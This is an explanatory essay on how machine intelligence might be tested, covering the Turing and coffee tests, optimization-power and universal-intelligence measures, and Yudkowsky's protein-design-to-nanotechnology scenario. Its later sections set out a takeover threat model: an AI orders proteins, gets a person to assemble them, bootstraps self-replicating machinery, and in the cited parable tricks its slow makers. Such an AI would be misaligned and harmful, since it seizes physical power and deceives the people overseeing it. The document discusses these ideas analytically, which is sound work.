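# When an AI Counts as Genuinely Intelligent: Nanotechnology, Money and Other Real-World Tests

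## What a test of machine intelligence has to specify

An operational criterion of machine intelligence specifies which observable performance would count as showing that a machine is intelligent. The many performances people have proposed include holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and doing a job that someone would otherwise pay a person to do. One of the most demanding criteria requires the machine to design proteins, use them to build molecule-sized machinery, and so gain the means to build on a large scale very quickly.

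Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, and two people who watch the same system can disagree indefinitely about whether it understands anything. A criterion is useful because it gives them a smaller question that they can settle by observation. The answer may also affect money and legal rights. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) describes passing the test as a marker for artificial general intelligence in commercial and legal matters. But somebody has to defend the smaller question as a fair substitute for the larger one.

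### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known substitute for the question "Can machines think?" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could supply it, which he found absurd. He instead described a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, exchange typed messages with an interrogator who tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

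Typing hides looks, voice and strength, so the game separates a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. The questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, which the witness gets wrong by a hundred after a pause of about thirty seconds. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but he argued that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine did play well.

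Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, in which each interrogator typed to one person and one machine at the same time. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, so they chose it more often than the real person. In a repeat with fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59%. Both models had a prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who uses slang. When GPT-4.5 had only a short instruction to convince the interrogator, plus some background information, its score fell to 36%. That was not reliably better than the 23% scored by ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

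That fall from 73% to 36% is a good reason to distrust the game as a measure of intellect. The same model produced both scores with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, and only the character it played changed. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and a witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that the witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest reading the game as a test of humanlikeness. They do not think slang alone explains the passes, since a machine has to seem more human than half the real people it is compared with. That is a fair point, but a capable machine still has to hide much of what it can do.

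Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, treat the game as a test of whether a player is credible as a member of a particular social world. In 36 games played in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two of them. Judges with different beliefs about what chatbots can do might have reached different verdicts on the same machine.

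### Five things to fix

Much of the disagreement over whether a machine has passed the Turing test concerns details that Turing left open. He set no duration and no number of games, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and scholars still dispute the scoring. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and many people quote this forecast as a pass mark. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the forecast from the test's criterion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats both numbers as adjustable.

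Whether a model passes can depend on the pass mark. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 without its persona correctly identified the human 64% of the time across both groups of participants. The model therefore passed if interrogators may be right up to 70% of the time, but failed, at least with the undergraduates, if they must do no better than chance. Turing's own comparison can't be applied to these results, because Jones and Bergen did not run the game with a man imitating a woman. ELIZA missed the 70% mark by less than three points among the paid online participants, which suggests that 70% is a weak pass mark.

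Time matters as well, though it is hard to say how much. When Temtsin ran the game with GPT-4 and no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes, so short games may explain some of the earlier passes. But the Finnish games, which also had no limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, ended in a pass. The two experiments used different models, prompts and judges, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time.

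A usable criterion therefore has to fix:

1. the task, including how unfamiliar its materials must be;
2. the resources, meaning prior training, tools, outside help, and the harness (the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions);
3. the time limit;
4. the pass mark, or threshold: how good the result must be, and in how many attempts out of how many;
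5. the judge, and what the judge knows beforehand.

### The coffee test

One test of machine intelligence requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* traces the idea to a 2007 magazine interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot. AI researchers turned his prediction into a test. The popular version, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* repeats, is a single sentence that sounds clear but leaves out details needed to run the test.

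The task is the easiest part of a test to specify. A longer version of the coffee test has the robot identify the coffee machine, work out the buttons and find the coffee in a cabinet. Someone still has to decide whether instant coffee counts and what happens if the house has no machine.

It is harder to specify which resources the machine may use. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a bedroom-tidying robot on data from about 104 homes before showing it in new ones. A new home may still count as unfamiliar after that training, since people have also seen many homes before they enter a new one. Giving the robot a floor plan in advance would be more suspect, and letting a remote operator take over when it gets stuck would invalidate the test. MIRI gives the real example of the driverless car, which an AI scientist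 of the 1960s might well have taken as a sign of general intelligence. Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in the country beforehand.

A test also has to specify a time limit. Rivière and Denain, who assess robots for the research group Epoch AI, let a robot take ten times as long as a person to fold laundry but only four times as long to assemble furniture. They reason that a slow household robot is still useful if its owner can leave the room. It is less obvious how much a test of intelligence, as opposed to usefulness, should penalize slowness, since slowness can come from clumsy motors as easily as from poor thinking.

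Passing a test can look like a larger achievement than it was. The roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges for robots and expected the hardest to remain unmet for a year or more. He told Scientific American that robots had met almost all of them within three months. Physical Intelligence, which attempted tasks from the series, reported an average success rate of around 52%. For most of the tasks, it had first collected a few hours of training data on that specific task. A challenge that a robot can pass with one filmed success is much weaker than one that requires nine successes in ten attempts.

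The judge might be the resident, an independent engineer or the company's own video editor, and the choice of judge can decide the result. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes a robot arm from the University of Edinburgh with seven joints. It takes spoken instructions, finds a mug by working out how to open drawers of a kind it has never encountered, and measures out the coffee. A judge who cares about coping with the unfamiliar might pass it, but one who insists that the robot must enter the house would not.

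For example, a test could give a robot an hour in each of twenty homes to make a cup of coffee that the resident is willing to drink. The homes would be chosen at random and absent from the training data, and the robot would have no remote operator. It would pass if it succeeded in at least eighteen homes. These numbers are arbitrary, but two people who accepted them beforehand could not easily disagree afterwards about whether the robot had passed.

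### Sufficient, necessary, or only evidence

They could still disagree about what the pass meant.

A criterion is sufficient for intelligence if everything that meets it is intelligent, so a single unintelligent thing that passes is enough to rule it out. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass a conversation test by looking up each reply in a vast table. Some theorists answer that no such table could pass in the actual world. Chess, however, failed as a criterion in practice. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but the machines that later beat the best players were special-purpose systems that could not take on other kinds of task.

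A criterion is necessary for intelligence if everything intelligent meets it. Winning Turing's game is not necessary, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an intelligent machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would lose as soon as somebody asked whether it was a machine. Turing offered success in the game as enough for thinking and drew no conclusion from failure.

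Most tests are best taken as evidence. The strength of the evidence from a pass is the probability that an intelligent system would pass divided by the probability that an unintelligent one would. Multiplying the prior odds of intelligence by this ratio gives the new odds. If a generally intelligent robot would pass the coffee test nine times in ten and a special-purpose one three times in ten, a pass triples the odds that the robot is generally intelligent, and a failure cuts them to a seventh. Announcing a test in advance can make a pass less informative. If engineers respond by building special-purpose coffee robots that also pass nine times in ten, the ratio drops to one and a pass no longer changes the odds.

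*The Turing test as interactive proof* describes two well-founded but contradictory attitudes. One is that the test is hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence. The other is that someone could only deny the intelligence of a machine that passed it in full out of orneriness. These attitudes conflict less if a pass counts as strong evidence of intelligence but not a guarantee.

The coffee test has played more than one of these roles. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap Meeting* reports that a participant proposed it as a *pons asinorum* for AI with a body. The phrase is an old nickname for a theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past, which suggests a hurdle on the way to intelligence. In the popular version, making the coffee is enough to show that a robot is intelligent. The two claims are independent. An intelligent person who is paralysed may be unable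 to make coffee, and a robot that makes it may be unable to do anything else.

### AGI and superintelligence

Tests also differ in how much intelligence they are meant to detect. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI with human breadth and ability, but definitions vary. *AGI*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, collects several. An early one, from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR itself uses the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. No single person could do all of that work,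 so an AI as broad and able as an ordinary adult would fall well short of METR's definition.

Superintelligence is a further step, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived prompted the article. It helps to distinguish level of ability from generality, the range of tasks a single system can do well. A pocket calculator has superhuman ability in a narrow range of tasks. In Agüera y Arcas's view, the first large language models were general, though barely articulate.

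A test has to specify whether its target is human-level intelligence or superintelligence, because a test that suits one misleads about the other. Almost any adult can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a robot's doing it is no evidence of superintelligence. A machine that cannot design and build a molecular factory may still be as able as any scientist alive, since no human could do it alone.

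### Proteins and machines of molecular size

Understanding the most demanding tests requires a little biology. DNA is a long molecule that carries information in the order of its chemical units, which come in four kinds. In a gene that codes for a protein, nearly every group of three units stands for one of twenty small molecules called amino acids. The ribosome, a machine inside the cell, reads a copy of the gene and links the amino acids into a chain in the matching order. This chain is a protein, and it typically folds into a compact shape a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A protein's shape largely determines what it does. For example, an enzyme has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on, and an antibody has a surface that fits part of a virus. Some proteins work by changing shape, and a few have no settled shape.

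Protein structure prediction means working out the shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. Protein design is the reverse problem of finding a chain that folds into a shape that will do a desired job. The search is enormous, since a chain of only 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. Once a designer has chosen a sequence, a laboratory can order DNA that encodes it and use living cells to make the protein. Experiments then show whether the protein folds and works as intended.

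Molecular nanotechnology would use machinery of about this size to build things, with control over where each atom or molecule goes. The term is narrower than "nanotechnology", which also covers very fine coatings and particles. Machines this small already work in cells. The ribosome assembles proteins piece by piece, and many bacteria swim using a rotary motor made of protein. The goal is machinery that could build what an engineer specifies, using materials tougher than protein. Designed proteins could be the first tools for this, because cells can already make them.

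### Three families of test

Tests of machine intelligence fall into three families. The first measures physical power, meaning how far and how fast a machine can change the material world. The second measures economic results, such as profits, growth, or whether machines could do people's jobs, which is the employment test proposed by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. The third measures cognition itself, either by how wide a range of problems one system can handle or by how quickly it learns to solve a new kind.

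## Intelligence as the power to steer the world towards a goal

The theory behind the tests of physical power comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Optimization* (2008) proposed judging a mind by how small a target it can hit among all the ways the world might turn out. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked only at outcomes for a practical reason. An AI could hack into the internet, build molecular nanotechnology and wipe out humanity even if people had dismissed it as mere machinery that isn't "really" intelligent.

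### Counting the outcomes

A chess player who faces Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, will struggle to predict its moves. It is much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky finds it useful to call a system an optimizer in cases like this, where an observer who thinks about its goals can predict the result better than the steps. His measure, optimization power, expresses how surprising the result would be if no optimizer had been at work. The post *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, explains the calculation, which has four steps:

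1. List every possible outcome.
2. Rank the outcomes by the system's own preferences, whatever the observer thinks of them.
3. Find the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share, which gives an answer in bits.

In one line:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

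Suppose a safe has a row of 20 switches, each either on or off. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings, and only one opens the safe. A machine whose goal is to open the safe and that finds this setting has hit a target of one in 1,048,576, which is 20 bits. If 1,024 of the settings would open the safe, the target is one in 1,024, and finding any of them counts as 10 bits. A system can also score bits without reaching the outcome it ranks highest. The 2023 review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calculates that reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

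Bits add up across independent problems, so opening two such safes takes 40 bits, which is a problem if the number is supposed to describe the machine. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores three bits for solving the puzzle once and six for solving it twice, though the robot is no better than before. The commenter proposed separating the optimization a system exerts on one occasion from the average amount to expect of it. A tester could estimate that average only from repeated trials.

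The second step can also go wrong, because nobody can read a system's preferences directly. Any exact sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so an observer could credit 30 bits to a mind that wanted precisely the sequence that came up. An observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the system wants and some to infer how powerful it is. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to accept these inferences only if they then predict further events well enough to justify the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to give it a goal, since "it always lands heads" predicts everything that "it wants to land heads" does.

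### What turns power into intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so optimization power alone is not enough. The word "cross-domain" excludes specialists such as Deep Blue, which had a great deal of optimization power in chess but none in any other domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a person can watch both and learn from them.

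The definition includes "efficient" mainly because of natural selection, which has produced butterflies and brains and works in every domain that affects survival. Judged by results alone, it would outrank any engineer. But *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of the October posts, points out that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and something like 10^44 experiments. Yudkowsky expects that human engineers given as much time and as many experiments would far surpass biology. He therefore suggests dividing optimization power by the resources a system used, such as time, computation and materials.

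### Eight criteria for a definition

The same post sets out what a good definition of intelligence should do, in eight lettered criteria.

- **A.** It should separate function from form. Yudkowsky compares the Turing test to the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true and no help to someone building an aeroplane.
- **B.** It should give a quantity. An engineer needs to know how much lift a wing produces and how much more it needs.
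- **C.** It should not be parochial to humans. An IQ test for machines resembles a "Fly-Q" test for aircraft, standardised on the average pigeon.
- **D.** It should allow comparison between systems that want different things. Average utility won't do, because adding 3 to all of a system's utilities or multiplying them by 5 changes the numbers but not the preferences.
- **E.** It should let an observer recognise intelligence without assuming beforehand what the system wants, or that it wants anything.
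- **F.** It should respect creative shortcuts. A chess test forbids a player to snatch the opponent's queen off the board, but in real life that might be a clever move.
- **G.** Ideally, an operational test could measure it.
- **H.** It should give a very high score to something that can "synthesize nanotechnology and build its own Dyson Sphere", and should not give one to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted to.

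A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its light for power. The wagon is simpler but still a small target, because randomly sawing boards and nailing them together will not produce one.

The physical tests come from Criterion H, which Yudkowsky offers as a check on definitions, not as an exam to run. Building a Dyson sphere is sufficient for a very high score, and being able to build a wagon is necessary for one. H provides no way to rank those who can build a wagon but not a Dyson sphere, a group that includes every human being.

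The wagon half is more doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone do not show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. If so, one failure to build a wagon would be weak evidence that a system is unintelligent. Yudkowsky's wording partly avoids this objection, since he writes of something that *couldn't* build one under favourable conditions, which would be much stronger evidence. But a machine with a very unfamiliar mix of abilities might be unable to build a wagon and still outthink people at nearly everything else.

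Optimization power may also fail to satisfy the sphere half. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin should not land heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power a search of the universe in case the coin survived. About half of all outcomes meet this goal, so the AI scores roughly one bit. Yudkowsky's posts suggest scoring the means as well as the end. Explorers who found alien cables made of a superb superconductor could credit the makers with solving the problem of moving electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for. Scoring the means would give the AI credit for the Dyson sphere, but only because an observer has decided that collecting energy is worth counting.

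### The price of criterion G

Yudkowsky admits that he gave up on G in his definition. An exact calculation is possible for small, formal problems, such as the switches on a safe, but not for any real-world problem. He says G conflicts with F and D. A tester gets a clean score by fixing the rules and the goal, but fixed rules exclude the shortcuts that F is meant to respect, and a fixed goal removes the differences in preference that D is meant to handle. If the tester fixes neither, the possible outcomes include every way the world could go.

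He defends the concept by pointing out that other useful ideals have the same defect. Nobody can perform an exact Bayesian update over all hypotheses either, yet probability theory still defines what people are trying to approximate with rougher methods. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it is less reassuring for testers, because forecasters can check rough probabilities against how often things happen. Testers can't check an estimate of the bits in a Dyson sphere that way, since they would have to arrange matter at random until one appeared.

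So the feats in H are the ones the measure cannot put a number on. People agree without calculating anything that a Dyson sphere is impressive, and the theory explains why they agree more than it replaces their judgement.

### Hanson on dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He recommended a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to all its inputs and features. An economist can then ask how much the output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same. For a chess program, this would mean measuring the effects of more memory and a better search method separately.

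An example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* itself supports his point. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives them equal scores. But random guessing would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40, and the second mind did it with only twice the computation. Yudkowsky agreed that the second mind was probably better designed.

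He still doubted that production theory could do the job. Economists can add up unlike inputs and outputs because markets put prices on them, but those prices depend on the judgement of others, such as hedge funds, whose own intelligence then affects the answer. Market prices also can't determine how smart a whole economy is, since a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently. It also makes no sense to count essays or drug designs like tonnes of steel, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Hanson acknowledged that it is hard to say which of a system's inputs or features count as its intelligence.

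Yudkowsky's fallback was to accept that he might get only a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. If one machine reaches 40 bits in an hour and another reaches 60 in a week, they can't be ranked until somebody gives them equal time. Accepting this means giving up criterion B, but a tester can use the weaker claim.

### Improbable results that are easy to get

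A commenter named Toby illustrated the next problem most clearly, with two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so producing either one scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. The second task is to output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet writing the song seems to take far more intelligence.

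Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the answer at once. It would be harder than the song for a solver that had to try strings at random, with a checker that answered only yes or no. What people call impressive depends on how quickly a short program for the task comes to mind, and he wanted to build that more complicated notion out of the simpler one. Another commenter answered that most real checkers give more than a yes or no. If the solver learns after each attempt how close it came, the string is again much easier than the song.

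Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had raised the general form of this objection under *Optimization* a month earlier. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if nothing guides the search. A simple program on modest hardware could therefore get a very high score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Yudkowsky answered that people should distinguish between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization its solution involves, and how much intelligence the solver used.

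That reply keeps the definition consistent, but Legg's complaint still applies to anyone testing a machine. The number of bits in a result depends on the result and the space of possible results. To learn about the mind that produced it, a tester also has to know what clues were available and whether someone else had already written the short program.

### Improbable compared with what

The calculation needs a way to weigh possible outcomes against each other. Counting works for switches, but most real outcomes are not separate items that can be counted. The 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* asked what "a million random tries" is supposed to mean for such outcomes.

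The usual fix is to specify a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the various outcomes if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits of optimization then mean that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance under the default. The hard part is then choosing the default. The wooden wagon is astronomically improbable if the default is atoms scattered at random, and less improbable if it is boards nailed together at random. If the default is an ordinary day in a wagon-maker's workshop, the score is close to zero. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made the same point by comparing getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert, and concluded that finding the right default is basically the entire problem.

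Another commenter defended the measure by saying that it was always relative to an observer's beliefs, since it measures how surprised someone would be if they thought no optimizer was present. This reading is coherent, but it means that two observers with different expectations can watch the same machine build the same wagon and correctly report different numbers of bits.

Ranking outcomes discards information too. The second best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One alternative in the review measures each outcome's utility upwards from the worst possible outcome, but this fails because anyone can lower the score by adding a catastrophe to the list, even one with no chance of happening. A second approach also failed, and the review ends with the search for a working measure still open.

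### Intelligence or just wealth

Hanson also asked how Yudkowsky's definition distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve improbable goals. A commenter illustrated the problem with a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein.

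The word "efficient" is supposed to deal with such cases. When a reader of *Optimization* objected that cutting off a man's limbs would apparently make him less intelligent, Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful. Intelligence, on his account, is how well the man uses whatever he still has, and a man who could shape the world as he wished without limbs would have to be very intelligent. By the same reasoning, the money in the account counts as a resource rather than as intelligence.

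The password is harder to classify because it is knowledge, and knowing things is normally part of being intelligent. Requiring success in many domains helps somewhat, since the idiot would have no advantage on problems that money cannot solve, though money solves a great many. Giving every candidate the same budget, equipment and prior information is more reliable. This matters especially for the physical tests. A mediocre AI with a national laboratory might build more than a brilliant one that can only send email, and an AI with no way to act on the world would score zero.

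### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg already had a rival measure when he criticised Yudkowsky's. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

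The terms are less forbidding than they look.

- **π** is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.
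- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.
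- **Υ(π)**, the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The weighting rewards agents that guess the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

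Universal intelligence avoids some of the problems with optimization power. The environment supplies the goal as a stream of rewards, so nobody has to infer what the agent wants. An agent's score sums its performance across environments, so the measure needs no separate clause for breadth. Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. For the same reason, a single spectacular feat would add little to an agent's score unless the ability behind it also worked in other environments.

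Unlike Yudkowsky, they leave efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. The example is persuasive about brain size but less so about time and trials, and their measure does reward agents that learn quickly from little data.

No one can compute Υ, because the sum covers infinitely many environments and no general procedure can find K. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would need to know what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

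*Universal Intelligence* suggests a test in which a tester generates random programs that describe environments, runs the agent in each, and weights its scores by program length. The tester could replace K with a related, computable quantity that also counts running time. The choice of baseline matters here too, because program length depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the computer language the programs are written in. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents. They also do not know how a human would score, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

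They are untroubled by the gap between definition and test, for a good reason. Statisticians check whether a sequence of digits is random by looking for many kinds of pattern. If they *defined* randomness as passing those checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as a fixed list of tasks, somebody could build an unintelligent system that performed every task on the list.

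### Ranking feats without a meter

One part of the theory does work in practice. A tester can sometimes tell that one feat takes at least as much optimization as another without estimating the bits for either. If every outcome that counts as success at the first feat also counts as success at the second, the first is a target no larger than the second, whatever the default distribution. Every working car is a working vehicle, for example, so building a car takes at least as much optimization as building a vehicle.

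This ranking works only for feats that nest in that way. It cannot compare a wooden wagon with a sonnet, or a new protein with a profitable year on the stock market, because the answer depends on the default. It also ranks only results, so a tester who wants to compare minds must still give them equal resources and find out how much of the work other people had already done.

In the test that runs from protein design to large-scale building, each stage is meant to require the one before it. If it does, a machine that gets further has hit a smaller target. But a tester cannot work out from the order of the stages how much smaller the target is, or at which stage a machine would have to be more intelligent than any human.

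## Building nanotechnology from protein design as the mark of high intelligence

The test of whether an AI can get from protein design to large-scale building began as a story about a very fast mind. Yudkowsky told it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering people who thought an AI would be no great threat because, however fast it thought, it could affect the world only as fast as the people following its orders.

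He asks the reader to imagine a human civilisation inside a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that creep along at microns (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. The people in the box would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms. Molecular nanotechnology is the obvious candidate, and Yudkowsky sketches a route to it:

1. The AI masters protein folding well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs in a larger chemical system.
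2. It orders the molecules from commercial laboratories and finds a person to put them together on its behalf.
3. The proteins form a crude first machine that, like a ribosome, can follow instructions from outside.
4. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and that one to build a better one still, until it has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky calls this "one imaginable fast pathway" and offers it as an illustration of what a fast mind might do, not as a test. He warns beforehand that every extra detail makes a story less probable, even though people often find the detailed version more believable. He says he doesn't know what the shortest route would be, because he hasn't had eons to think about it.

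### Rapid infrastructure

The AI in the story seeks what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, "means of manipulating the external world on a large scale in fast time". He chose nanotechnology as his example partly because very small machines can work very fast. The engineer Eric Drexler, who analysed how such machinery might work in *Nanosystems* (1992), described molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million mechanical operations per second.

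The other reason is that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable and available everywhere, whereas an engine factory has to machine every piston to size. A machine that can put atoms together could therefore build a copy of itself, and the two could build two more. Forty doublings turn a millionth of a gram into about a tonne, as long as there is enough energy and raw material.

Yudkowsky writes that people who hear the word "intelligence" tend to think of Einstein, so they imagine AIs that patent inventions, publish important papers and make money on the stock market. These achievements are too ordinary to make his point, since an AI like that would be about as dangerous as a hostile human genius. On a scale that starts with the amoeba, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot, and he doubts that AI would cross the whole gap below the dot and then stop inside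 it. He suggests comparing our civilisation with one a century or a millennium ahead, which might have nanotechnology and interstellar travel, though he calls this comparison unreliable too.

The chapter also contains a good argument for judging intelligence by physical power. Yudkowsky complains that people say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had unimpressive claws and teeth, and no other animal could have guessed that they would one day drive tanks. Humans gained their control over matter by thinking, but it took a great many people a very long time, so it is weaker evidence about what a single mind could do.

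### A week, or 19,500 years

Yudkowsky guesses that the route might take about a week from the moment the AI can solve protein folding. The guess assumes a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. He argues that physics allows this, since the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a junction between nerve cells uses more than a million times the theoretical minimum of energy. At that speed a subjective year passes every 31 seconds, and a week contains some 19,500 of them. (Without the rounding it is nearer 19,200.)

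A week leaves hardly any time for trial and error. Some laboratories of the period advertised a 72-hour turnaround, so the AI could place at most two orders in sequence. It would have to get nearly everything right by reasoning alone, and critics dispute whether any mind could do that.

On the other hand, a laboratory with a thousand staff gets through 19,500 working years in about two decades. A mind that built nanotechnology in a week at this speed might be no cleverer than a good engineer, only faster. The writer Vernor Vinge called such a mind, human-like but much faster, "weak superintelligence". He doubted that speed was all that mattered, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence helps in principle because it counts time and computation as resources, but someone who saw only the finished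 machinery could not tell how much of the success came from speed and how much from insight.

*That Alien Message*, a parable Yudkowsky also published in 2008, has humans as the fast minds. They discover that they live in a simulation whose makers are slow and rather dim. They spend about a century on the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, trick an alien into mixing some vials, and go through three generations of nanomachines. From the first exchange of messages, all this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a speed-up of about 60 billion times. Even at this speed, the humans depend on experiments the aliens have already done. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did.

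### Biology as an existence proof

All of this matters only if such machines are possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses examples from biology to argue that they are. Algae are already microscopic factories that run on sunlight and make copies of themselves. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain takes just over two. Their ribosomes can follow instructions for an enormous variety of proteins, and bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines have nearly the same ribosomes. Cells also make hard materials that are not protein, such as wood and the mineral in bone, by first making enzymes that assemble them. This part of the argument is very secure, because one working example is enough to prove that such machines are possible.

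The supplement then argues that engineers could do much better than cells, partly because protein is a weak material. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds of times, weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. This weakness suits natural selection because a small mutation in a loosely held molecule often produces a slightly different molecule that still works, whereas a change to a tightly bonded one is less likely to produce anything useful. An engineer who can plan ahead doesn't need a material that tolerates random changes.

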